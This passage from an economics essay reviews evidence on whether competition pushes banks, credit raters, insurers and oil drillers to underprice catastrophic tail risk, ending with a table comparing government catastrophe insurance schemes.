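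In the draft, professionals who did not see a ranking table put 87.8% of their wealth in the risky asset. Those who saw one put in 104.1%, so on average they borrowed to invest. The leaders invested about 95% with or without the table, but each step down the ranking added 5.7 percentage points. Linking pay to rank made little further difference. In the published version, the students reacted to their rank only when their pay depended on it.

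Other experiments found similar effects. *Skill, effort, luck* (Krull, Pelster and Steinorth, 2024) found that when rank reflected effort or skill, people in last place increased their risk-taking by 17.55 percentage points more than people in first place. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) found that publicly announcing the winners or losers had little effect on professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk.

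Kirchler and colleagues modelled their risky asset on the German stock market index, so their experiment tested ordinary ups and downs rather than tail risk. Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler came closer to tail risk in *Rank matters* (2014), where 180 students in Gothenburg chose among assets that all had an average return of zero. One type had a five-in-six chance of gaining 15 tokens and a one-in-six chance of losing 75, much like selling insurance against a disaster. Another type did the opposite, like a lottery ticket. The students played for 12 periods in groups of ten. The table shows how much they invested in the type with the rare large loss.

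| What the students saw | Average share in the asset with the rare large loss | How much more the leader held than the person in last place |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own results | 47.5% | 5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Everyone's results, with no effect on pay | 43.9% | 27 points |
| Everyone's results, with pay based on rank | 47.3% | 17 points (weakly significant) |

The students put almost half of their money in this asset even when they had nobody to compete with. Rankings did not raise that average, but they shifted the risk of a rare large loss towards the leaders, who could protect their position with small, frequent gains. Students who had fallen behind preferred the lottery tickets. This differs from Rajan's account, in which managers take tail risk to avoid falling behind. This shift is still worrying if the leaders in a real market hold most of the money.

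The large loss had a one in six chance each period, so someone who held the asset throughout had an 89% chance of suffering it at least once. Real catastrophes are much rarer. These experiments can show how people invest when they see their rank, but the students had no customers, so the experiments do not test whether careful firms lose business to careless ones.

### Promises of government aid

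Economists have also tested for charity hazard in the laboratory. Brunette, Cabantous and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of governmental assistance on insurance demand under ambiguity*, found that a fixed amount of public support lowered what people would pay for full insurance. But the choices were hypothetical, as Robinson and colleagues point out, and each participant faced situations both with and without aid, so the contrast may have affected their answers.

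Robinson and colleagues gave each of 200 students in Amsterdam 60,000 units of experimental money and asked them to make a series of decisions about flood insurance. The chance of a flood was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Rarer floods did proportionally more damage, so the expected loss was always 60 units. Premiums ranged from 30 to 240 units. One student could win up to €600 and 48 others up to €60, depending on their choices, while the rest received only a fee for taking part.

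Some students learned that they would get no aid. In other versions of the experiment, the government would certainly pay half of any uninsured damage, or had a one in two chance of paying all of it. Both kinds of aid lowered demand for insurance. Demand did not fall in a version where one political commentator was sure that the government would pay for everything and another was sure that it would pay nothing.

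The aid in the experiment went only to people without insurance, so buying a policy meant giving up the aid. The result therefore does not count against the kind of backstop that Braun and colleagues modelled.

Surveys give mixed evidence on how much uncertain aid reduces demand for insurance. Robinson and colleagues describe one in which expected relief reduced insurance more in Austria, where a public fund makes partial aid fairly certain, than in Germany, where past aid was generous but less predictable. That result agrees with their own experiment. But in a Dutch survey, people wanted less flood insurance even when government compensation was only a possibility.

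*Charity hazard in climate adaptation* (Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in western Mongolia. During the extreme winter of 2020–21, a randomised programme gave some households cash to help them prepare. The payments had almost no effect on how many households bought livestock insurance. The estimate rules out a large fall in purchases but not a small one. It may also understate the effect of a standing promise of aid, because a household that received cash once may not expect it again.

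Many people without insurance may not be counting on government aid. *Disaster Aid and Support for Mandatory Insurance* (Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which German households expected little aid after a severe flood. After being told how generous past aid had been, they expected more and became more supportive of compulsory flood insurance, mainly because they thought it fairer. Uninsured households in low-risk areas reacted most strongly. Being told that the government had announced cuts to flood aid did not significantly change what households expected, perhaps because they doubted that the government would refuse to help after a flood.

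## Evidence from banks, credit raters and fund managers

Banks, credit rating agencies and investment funds can lose customers to rivals, unlike the students in these experiments. They also report results every year, so economists can check whether firms took more tail risk, or measured it less well, when competition increased. Because risky firms may attract more rivals, the best studies look for changes in competition that the firms did not cause.

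### American banks after deregulation

For most of the twentieth century, American states did not let banks from other states open subsidiaries. In 1982 they began to lift these bans, some alone and some through agreements with other states, until a federal law removed the rest in 1995. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used this piecemeal process to estimate how much competition each bank faced. Banks tend to expand into nearby places, so when California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north. For each bank and year, the researchers listed the states whose banks could enter its markets and gave nearer states more weight.

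This let them compare banks in the same state and year. A recession in California might have affected both the reform and the health of the state's banks, but it would not explain why banks near Arizona became riskier than banks elsewhere in the state.

The study covered 446 banking groups from 1987 to 1995. It measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. The estimates imply that tail risk rose by about 50% when a bank went from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition. Profits and franchise values fell, as in Hellmann and colleagues' model. Banks also lent more to new customers, whom they knew less well.

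However, the overall volatility of the banks' shares also rose by about 50%. Competition seems to have made banks riskier in general, and these figures give no evidence that they neglected tail risk more than other risks. A bank's 13 worst days of the year are also much less severe than a catastrophe.

Other studies of the same reforms are more favourable to competition. Jayaratne and Strahan found in 1998 that deregulation reduced bad loans. Jiang and colleagues doubt this result, partly because banks can manipulate their accounts. Yet in *Competition and bank opacity* the same three economists found that competition made banks manipulate their accounts less, which is evidence against the view that competition generally makes firms hide risk. Jiang, Levine and colleagues also found, in *Bank deregulation and corporate risk*, that the companies borrowing from banks became less risky. Banks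 can become riskier even when their borrowers become safer, as in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model.

Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Does More Banking Competition Actually Make Our Financial System Safer?* (2026), a summary of research on bank risk, recommends stricter capital requirements and supervision wherever governments open banking to competition. That would support regulation rather than state insurance.

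### What careful banks gave up

If caution is a competitive disadvantage, banks with strong risk controls should earn less in quiet years. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk controls of 72 American banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The scores were based partly on whether one officer was responsible for risk across the whole firm and how much standing that officer had.

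Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns in 2007 and 2008. An earlier version of the paper (2010) found that banks with strong controls had held fewer privately issued mortgage securities.

These controls had no visible cost. From 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger controls earned a higher return on assets, although the difference was largest during the crisis. In normal years, their shares performed no differently from other banks' shares. This is evidence against the first step of the argument, but it is limited because Ellul and Yerramilli chose their banks from the 100 largest at the end of 2007. A careful bank that had shrunk or sold itself to a rival in the 1990s would be missing.

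The study also suggests that crises do little to remove or reform careless banks. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls than others over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz similarly found that the financial institutions that did worst in 1998 were among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

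### Models that lowered capital requirements

Regulators can unintentionally reward banks for understating risk. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank that estimated a lower chance of default could hold less capital against the same loan. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined individual German loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they gained most from it. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

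These were ordinary defaults, but the rules use the same estimates to calculate how much a bank could lose in an extreme year, so the error also affects the estimate of extreme losses. The banks apparently knew they were understating the risk of some loans to the regulator, because they charged higher interest on those loans.

Large banks used the capital they saved to lend more, and Behn and colleagues found that this took business from smaller banks without their own models. Banks that understated risk therefore gained market share, much as the first step predicts, but the capital rules had created their advantage. A regulator could remove it by setting the same capital charge for every bank.

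### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit rating agencies provide a more direct test because their business is estimating the risk of rare losses. They grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for bonds already in default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and anything lower is "junk". The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, while investors use it for free. For a long time, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating business. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

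Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most kinds of transport. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to test whether the two older agencies changed their behaviour. They compared each industry across years and removed any trend common to all industries.

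Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after the researchers controlled for each firm's finances. The effect was stronger for firms with more debt, which had more to gain from a good rating.

Ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In industries where Fitch issued 13% of ratings, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch issued 31%. This result depends on fewer than 200 defaults, and its size varies with the method. When the researchers averaged the data by industry and year, the link between ratings and defaults weakened by only 14% over the same range.

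Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had chosen to expand in industries where ratings were already rising or where defaults were hard to foresee. They found no sign of the first, since Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing. Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults equally well whether Fitch's share was high or low, which suggests that defaults were no harder to foresee where its share was high.

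Becker and Milbourn also estimated what Fitch's share in each industry would have been if it had moved in a straight line from its 1995 level to about 35%, the same final level for every industry. The predicted increase therefore depended only on Fitch's starting share, and would be much larger in an industry where Fitch started at 5% than in one where it started at 30%. Ratings rose more in industries with a larger predicted increase. The effect was even bigger by this method, though Becker and Milbourn advise against relying on its exact size.

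Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*. They used the same measure of competition but accounted differently for unobserved differences between industries. Their result seriously challenges the claim that competition raised ratings, but it challenges the finding about defaults less directly. Evidence on government debt ratings is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

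Ratings can also be inaccurate when agencies face less competition. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened American financial regulation. The effect was strongest where Fitch's market share was low and the older agencies had the most reputation to protect. An agency that fears blame for a missed default can protect itself by being too pessimistic.

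### Matching a rival's assumptions

Before the financial crisis, the agencies also rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling loans or bonds and dividing the income into layers. The AAA layer loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so its size depends on a judgement about tail risk, especially how likely the loans or bonds are to default together.

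*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compares the assumptions that Moody's and S&P used for 716 CDOs. The two agencies' estimates differed by an average of 57% for how strongly defaults were linked and 30% for the chance of default. Yet in a larger sample, when both agencies rated a layer and either gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

The agencies could reach the same rating by departing from their own models. If S&P's model allowed 70% of a pool to be rated AAA and S&P approved 80%, it had adjusted upward by 10 points. Griffin and colleagues found that when Moody's model allowed 10 points more than S&P's, S&P adjusted by about 7 points. When S&P's model was laxer, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5 points.

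Each agency set its method and criteria before a bank brought it a particular deal, so the gap between the models did not result from bargaining over that deal. Comparing the final ratings would have been much less informative, because each agency might have been reacting to the other.

An adjustment could still have been justified, for example if S&P knew something good about a CDO that its model left out. CDOs with large adjustments should then have done no worse later, but an S&P adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a later S&P downgrade by 93%. S&P also downgraded CDOs more severely than Moody's did where it had originally judged the underlying loans riskier than Moody's had. S&P's original assessment contained useful information that it set aside when it gave the rating.

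S&P also tended to approve less than its model allowed when Moody's model was stricter, although it had no competitive reason to. Griffin and colleagues suggest this happened because banks designed many CDOs around Moody's model, but they cannot rule out other explanations.

Eric Kolchinsky, who managed the Moody's team that rated many of these CDOs, told the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about the pressure. After he refused one questionable deal, the banker took it to another agency and still got two AAA ratings, as the first step of the argument predicts.

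But the rating agency's customer was the bank selling the CDO, which wanted a high rating whether or not it was accurate. The investors who lost money had not chosen the agency. A homeowner who buys cheap insurance would much prefer an insurer that can pay claims, so competition need not affect insurers in the same way. It may not even affect all rating agencies in the same way. Griffin and colleagues mention research by Xia in which S&P's ratings improved after it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay.

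### Funds that sell and buy disaster cover

Foster and Young showed that a fund manager could fake skill by selling insurance against a disaster. Some hedge fund returns look like payment for such insurance. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2015) examined hedge funds from 1996 to 2012. By the usual measures, the funds beat the market by 6% to 10% a year before fees. But their returns were hard to distinguish from those of a simple rule for selling put options, which pay the buyer when share prices fall. Jurek and Stafford thought these returns could be a fair reward for bearing the risk of a crash. Investors who mistook them for skill would still have underestimated that risk.

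In *Characteristics of Risk and Return in Risk Arbitrage*, Mitchell and Pulvino (2001) used 4,750 mergers to study the returns from betting that announced mergers will go through. Like selling insurance against a crash, this strategy lost money along with the stock market only when the market fell steeply. It still earned 4% a year more than this crash risk could explain.

Funds that buy insurance against disasters lose money in most years, and their clients may leave before the insurance pays out. In 2005, Michael Burry's fund, Scion Capital, began buying insurance against defaults on risky American mortgages. When investors tried to withdraw their money the next year, Burry did not let them take out the part tied up in these contracts. The contracts made a large profit in 2007. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, gave up some of its crash protection shortly before markets fell in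 early 2020, and Bloomberg reported that it missed a payout of more than $1 billion.

Both stories are famous because a crash followed. CalPERS's managers said the protection was expensive and they had cheaper ways to limit losses. Such protection has often been overpriced, so a client who gives it up may be making a reasonable choice.

### Ignorance, bailouts and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

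In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, and he expected trouble when funding became scarce. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a single bank could not stop making these loans without losing staff and future business. Few executives have described this competitive pressure so openly. But Citigroup's heaviest losses came from top-rated mortgage CDOs, which Prince said he had thought were almost risk-free.

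Many people who worked with mortgage securities seem to have been equally mistaken. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases and sales of 400 managers who worked with these securities. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold their homes or put off buying, but they were no more cautious than lawyers and financial analysts in other fields. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because S&P's own model had identified many of the CDOs that it later downgraded most, and banks with strong risk controls had avoided some of the losses.

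Expected bailouts also encourage risk-taking. Germany's public savings banks lost their government guarantees after a legal settlement in 2001. Gropp, Gründl and Güttler (2014) found in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* that these banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while other German banks did not make the same change. Guarantees cannot explain what happened at the rating agencies, since the government did not guarantee their debts. Regulation probably contributed, because banks and insurers needed less capital for highly rated securities and so wanted more of them.

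Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after disregarding its own model's estimates of its interest-rate risk. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's review published that April found that the bank had breached its own long-term limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, with rates rising, the bank changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which brought the measured risk back within the limit even though it held the same bonds. It also removed hedges that would have protected it.

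The Federal Reserve attributed these decisions to a focus on short-run profits. A bank without rivals could have the same focus, so the case is better evidence that managers will adjust a model to suit themselves than that competition forces them to.

More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to watch it closely. Most did not react until March 9, 2023, when they withdrew $42 billion in a day. Three days later the government promised to repay all deposits, including the uninsured ones.

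The Federal Reserve admitted in its review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses either. It also blamed a loosening of the rules for mid-sized banks after 2018. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argued that the review should have put more weight on inflation and on the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. If this is right, the Federal Reserve helped to cause the losses, missed the danger as the bank's supervisor and then judged its own performance.

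## Evidence from insurers and oil drillers

Banks' tail risk seldom has its own price, so researchers have to infer it from share prices, ratings or capital. In Florida, hurricane risk is priced through insurance and makes up much of what homeowners pay. Texas oil drillers also had to pay for their risk after 2001, when a new law made them buy cover for the damage they might leave behind. In both industries, economists could track which firms gained business and what later happened to them.

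### Florida's weakly capitalised insurers

Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 Florida insurers in 1992, and many others left the state. *When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) studies the companies that replaced them. Insurers rated only by AM Best or Standard & Poor's, the long-established agencies, collected more than $3 billion in premiums in 2007 but $2.1 billion in 2018. Newer insurers, rated by a smaller agency called Demotech, had almost no customers in the 1990s but more than half the market by 2018.

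| | Newer insurers | Traditional insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Average assets | $300 million | over $3 billion |
| Operate in only one state | 56% | 10% |
| Share of premiums from home insurance | 70% | 25% |
| Share of premiums passed to reinsurers | nearly 50% | under 15% |
| Became insolvent, 2009–2022 | 19% | none |

The newer insurers met the legal minimum for capital, but their ratio of capital to the amount regulators required was on average 57% lower than the traditional insurers'. After adjusting for risk, they also charged about $38 a year less per $100,000 of cover, or $133 less on a house insured for $350,000. Much of their growth came between 2006 and 2015, when no hurricane made landfall in Florida. This resembles the earlier example of two insurers, though the price difference is much smaller.

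But the traditional insurers also dropped customers, which companies in a price war do not usually do. Each year they cancelled or declined to renew 11% of their policies, and a larger share in the riskiest counties. Florida regulates home insurance premiums, so some careful insurers may have left because they could not charge enough. The state also moved customers by paying private companies up to $100 for each policy they took over from its own insurer. Newer insurers made up over 95% of the companies that took part. Sastry and colleagues find signs of both undercutting and retreat, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

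One of the newer insurers, Magnolia, opened in April 2008 with an A rating and took over more than 100,000 policies by the end of the year, many of them on the coast. It expected claims to consume 25% of its premiums, but they consumed 47%, and its reinsurance also cost far more than planned. It was in liquidation by April 2010, although no hurricane had struck Florida since it opened. Magnolia had too little capital even for ordinary losses, so its failure is poor evidence about tail risk in particular.

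### Who accepted the ratings

Most homeowners with a mortgage must have insurance. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, accept a loan only if the home's insurer has a high enough rating. Claims Journal reported that 99.7% of the Demotech ratings in the researchers' sample were A or higher, high enough to qualify.

Sastry and colleagues estimated that if AM Best had rated the same companies, about 67% would have missed Freddie Mac's minimum and 21% would have missed Fannie Mae's. Their statistical model explains about 60% of the variation in AM Best's actual ratings, so its predictions could be wrong for any one insurer. Separate data on failures show that 19% failed over 14 years, more than Demotech's own estimates implied. Those estimates gave these grades a 2% to 10% chance of failure within ten years, or roughly 3% to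 14% over 14 years.

Mortgage lenders seem to have known which insurers were weak. After policies in a county passed from the state's insurer to the newer companies, lenders sold more of their existing mortgages there to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which charge no extra fee when a home's insurer is weak. Where local insurers were close to failing, lenders also turned down more applications for loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, but not for loans they could sell. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, defaults on loans just small enough to sell rose by 70%, while defaults on slightly larger ones did not rise.

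Lenders therefore judged insurers' safety well when their own money was at stake. Homeowners had less information, and an insurer could win their business with a low price and a rating that satisfied Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders. Stricter rules at the two companies would have removed much of this advantage, but some homeowners might then have found no private insurer.

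According to ProgramBusiness' *Small Ratings Firm Under Scrutiny Amid Insurance Market Instability*, Demotech's founder, Joseph Petrelli, similarly argues that its ratings give people access to cover in markets that would otherwise be uninsurable. He blames the failures on rapid changes that nobody foresaw. Demotech has also cut its reported default rate for A-rated insurers from 10% to 1.9% by leaving out companies that failed after it had stopped rating them. This method lets an agency improve its record by dropping an insurer shortly before it collapses.

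In December 2025, three Democratic senators asked Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac why they still accepted Demotech's ratings, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Lawmakers Launch Probe Into Insurance Rating Firm Demotech* (2025). Florida's regulators had earlier criticised Demotech for planning to downgrade 17 insurers, according to a July 2022 news report cited in the senators' letter (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2025). A regulator that fears a shortage of insurance has its own reason to overlook weak capital. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, find that American capital rules assess insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes less adequately than AM Best does.

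A careless insurer can harm careful ones even after it fails, because guaranty funds pay its claims with money collected from the surviving companies in the same state. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) finds that well-capitalised insurers respond by selling less cover in states where others have failed, partly to reduce their own contributions. This pushes careful firms out of the market even when no rival undercuts them.

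The shift to weaker insurers has continued and extends beyond Florida. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) describes American home insurers reorganising as smaller firms with little capital and moving business into "surplus lines", a lightly regulated part of the market where customers have fewer protections.

### Texas makes its drillers buy cover

Oil and gas wells can leak into groundwater if nobody seals them after they stop producing. A Texas driller that went bankrupt could leave this job to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond or similar cover, which would pay some of the cost of sealing its wells if the driller did not. Insurers set the price of this cover based on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

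Boomhower (2019) used this law to test the judgment-proof problem in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. The smallest fifth of drillers each had annual revenue below about $27,000. In the online appendix, Boomhower estimates that one abandoned well causes about $120,000 in damage, mostly from the risk to groundwater. That estimate rests on strong assumptions, but many of these companies could not pay even a much smaller amount.

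The requirement took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The table shows the percentage of drillers that left the industry in that year and in the years before and after it.

| Size of driller | Year before | Year of the requirement | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
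| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output also fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of the companies that stayed when the requirement began to apply to them, while licence renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect. Many of the wells kept producing under new owners. Of the smaller drillers' better-quality sites, 12.8% changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in nearby years. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

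Environmental harm fell much more than output. Departing companies abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures cover the whole state, because many records did not identify the driller, so they cannot show that small companies caused the improvement.

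The small companies with the worst environmental records left, and violations fell among small drillers but barely changed among large ones, as the judgment-proof account predicts. Before 2001, small drillers could profitably run wells that a company liable for the full damage might have sold or closed. A fixed cost such as paperwork could also have driven out small companies, but it would not explain either pattern. Ignorance does not explain the results well either, because it would have to be concentrated in the companies with the least to lose.

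This is good evidence that firms which cannot pay for harm take business from those that can. It supports state insurance much less, because Texas made drillers buy private cover rather than insuring them itself. Shavell's concern that such rules shut out firms that ought to operate seems less serious here, since some of the lost production may have cost society more than it was worth. The study also depends on harm that happens often enough to count, with more than 500 blowouts recorded in Texas between 1990 and early 2014. This evidence does not show how insurers would price a disaster that happens once a century.

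The law did not remove the problem entirely. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells tend to pass to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produces is 5 percentage points less likely to have a proper seal than one that was never sold, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Large companies may be selling their liabilities to buyers who will never pay them. Some sales have a more innocent explanation, which is that small companies can have lower running costs and keep an old well going for longer.

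Sealing a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000, and the cover that states require is often too small to make sealing worthwhile, according to *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes how a company called Remnant bought several hundred old wells in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Researchers and activists call this practice "the playbook".

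### Price-cutting before insurance crises

The price-cutting that Harrington and Danzon studied ended in a crisis in the mid-1980s, when American insurers suddenly raised the price of business liability cover and refused to insure some customers. *"Crises" in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) reports evidence of excessive price-cutting before a later crisis in the insurance that doctors buy against claims from patients.

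These studies suggest that the pattern can recur among insurers that have seen it before. A malpractice insurer can charge too little for years before anyone finds out, including its own managers, because patients may file lawsuits long after an operation. Hurricane claims arrive within weeks of a storm, but Florida went ten years without a hurricane, so there too a long time passed between the sale of cheap policies and the losses that showed they were underpriced.

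### Free terrorism cover

Insurers kept providing the free terrorism cover that Buffett described even after several attacks before 2001. Trout notes that those attacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars but drew little reaction from American insurers. The attacks of September 11 caused insured losses of $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged heavily for it, and at Chicago's O'Hare Airport the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

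The new price was probably too high, because insurers had just lost much of their capital and reinsurance is usually most expensive after a catastrophe. That increase is therefore not a reliable measure of the earlier mistake. But the old price for terrorism was zero, which must have been too low after the earlier attacks.

Competition might explain this, since an insurer that excluded terrorism or charged for it could have lost customers to one that did neither. However, there is little sign that careful insurers tried either and lost business. Strong and weak companies alike made the mistake, including Buffett's General Re, which had plenty of capital to lose. They also corrected it within months, while facing as many rivals as before. But the attacks had changed what customers would accept, so an insurer could now charge for terrorism without seeming to invent a danger.

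Trout concludes that insurers "completely failed to foresee" such an attack. But Buffett admitted that he had seen the danger, which suggests that at least one large reinsurer neglected a risk it knew about.

### Insurers that have coped

Cyber insurance is Trout's main example of a new catastrophe risk that insurers have priced fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world and caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4% that year. This was lower than in previous years and below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. Cyber premiums stayed stable for the next two years. Among the specialist insurers that cover the largest and most complex risks, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017.

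Cyber cover was apparently expensive in 2017, which is evidence against the claim that competition always drives the price of tail risk too low. But the figure is weaker evidence that insurers charged enough for cyber risk than it seems, because much of the NotPetya loss fell outside cyber insurance. The drug company Merck alone sought $1.4 billion under its property policies. Property insurers had been covering cyberattacks without clearly meaning to, much as they had covered terrorism.

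A low loss ratio in one year is also weak evidence about the tail. Suppose an insurer pays out 32% of its premiums in a normal year, and once a century an attack costs it 30 times its yearly premiums. Its average loss ratio is then 62%, which is above the usual target, but in 99 years out of 100 it looks very profitable. Trout cites an estimate that a once-in-250-years cyber loss would cost American insurers $30 billion, ten times the NotPetya figure. Insurers exclude some events and cap what they pay for others, so they may survive a cyber catastrophe by leaving most of the loss to their customers.

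Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the rush to remote work. The market had many competitors, and insurers quickly raised their premiums. Loss ratios later returned to their earlier level.

The reinsurers Swiss Re, founded in 1863, and Munich Re, founded in 1880, both paid claims after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. They have competed for more than a century while charging enough to survive, so competition does not inevitably destroy careful firms. Their customers are insurance companies, which can check whether a reinsurer is likely to pay, but some still buy from weaker ones. In Florida, for example, the newer home insurers used fewer reinsurers with good ratings than the traditional companies did. Surviving firms are also the easiest to find, and the survival of these two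 does not show how many careful rivals closed.

### Competition or ignorance

Trout concludes from cyber insurance, terrorism, pandemics and nuclear power that insurers price a danger competently once they recognise it, but fail when they have never considered it. Trout works for an AI insurance business, which would benefit if people believed that insurers price recognised dangers well. The conclusion also suggests that ignorance matters more than competition, which the other cases in this section can test.

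If insurers underprice catastrophes out of ignorance, strong and weak insurers should make the same mistake and correct it after the first large loss. If they do so because firms with limited liability compete with each other, some insurers should charge less than others for a danger that everyone knows about, those with the least to lose should charge the least, and the underpricing should return after a disaster.

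Terrorism fits the first pattern better, apart from Buffett's admission, while Florida fits the second. Every insurer there must have known about hurricanes after Andrew, yet thinly capitalised companies took half the market and almost one in five failed. Ignorance may have played some part, since companies could still have underestimated what hurricanes would cost, but it does not explain why only newer insurers failed.

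This could easily go undetected in Trout's cases. They do not include hurricanes or medical malpractice, and the evidence on cyber cover comes mostly from industry-wide loss ratios, which can look healthy even when some insurers are close to failing. American insurers sell nuclear insurance, another of the successes, through a single pool that has no competitors.

Florida only partly fits the first step of the argument. The traditional insurers lost customers there, but none failed. They operated in 27 states on average, so they could shrink in Florida and earn money elsewhere until prices improved. A careful insurer that sold only hurricane cover in Florida could not have waited so long.

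## The record of government catastrophe insurance

Florida's traditional insurers could leave because other insurers took on their customers, at times mainly Citizens, which is run by the state. Many governments insure catastrophes in some way. If the second step of the argument is right, their schemes should cover losses that private firms refuse to insure, without leaving taxpayers with an unplanned bill.

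These schemes are hard to compare fairly with private insurance because governments seldom enter a market that works. According to *Public-Private Partnership in the Management of Natural Disasters* (Perazzini, 2020), state insurers usually begin after private companies, fearing for their solvency, cut back their cover or charge too much for it, and uninsured citizens demand help after a disaster. The risks that reach the state are therefore worse than the ones private firms kept. A public scheme that loses money may have done no worse than a private insurer would have with the same houses, and one with a large surplus may have been lucky. Comparing the schemes with each other is somewhat fairer, though they cover different dangers.

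| Scheme | Who must take part | Pricing | Who pays for the largest losses | Debts and public money so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flood programme | Owners with mortgages in high-risk zones | By property since 2021, with a limit on yearly rises | The programme, with loans from the Treasury | $22.5 billion owed in early 2025, after Congress cancelled $16 billion |
| US terrorism programme | Insurers must offer cover, most businesses may decline it | Insurers choose, and pay no federal premium | The Treasury pays 80% above each insurer's deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion | None |
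| Florida's hurricane fund | Home insurers | Expected loss plus a margin for reserves | The fund up to a limit, then insurers | Surcharges on policyholders until 2014 |
| Citizens (Florida) | Nobody | By the state, with a limit on yearly rises | Other Florida policyholders, through surcharges | Deficits after the storms of 2004 and 2005 |
| Pool Re (Britain) | Member insurers must offer cover, businesses may decline it | By location until 2025, now by insurers | The Treasury, through a loan without limit | None |
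| CCR (France) | Everyone who insures property | Flat surcharge on the premium | The state, without limit | Guarantee used once, for losses in 1999 |
| Consorcio (Spain) | Everyone who insures property | Flat rate on the sum insured | The state, without limit | None |

### Flood insurance in the United States

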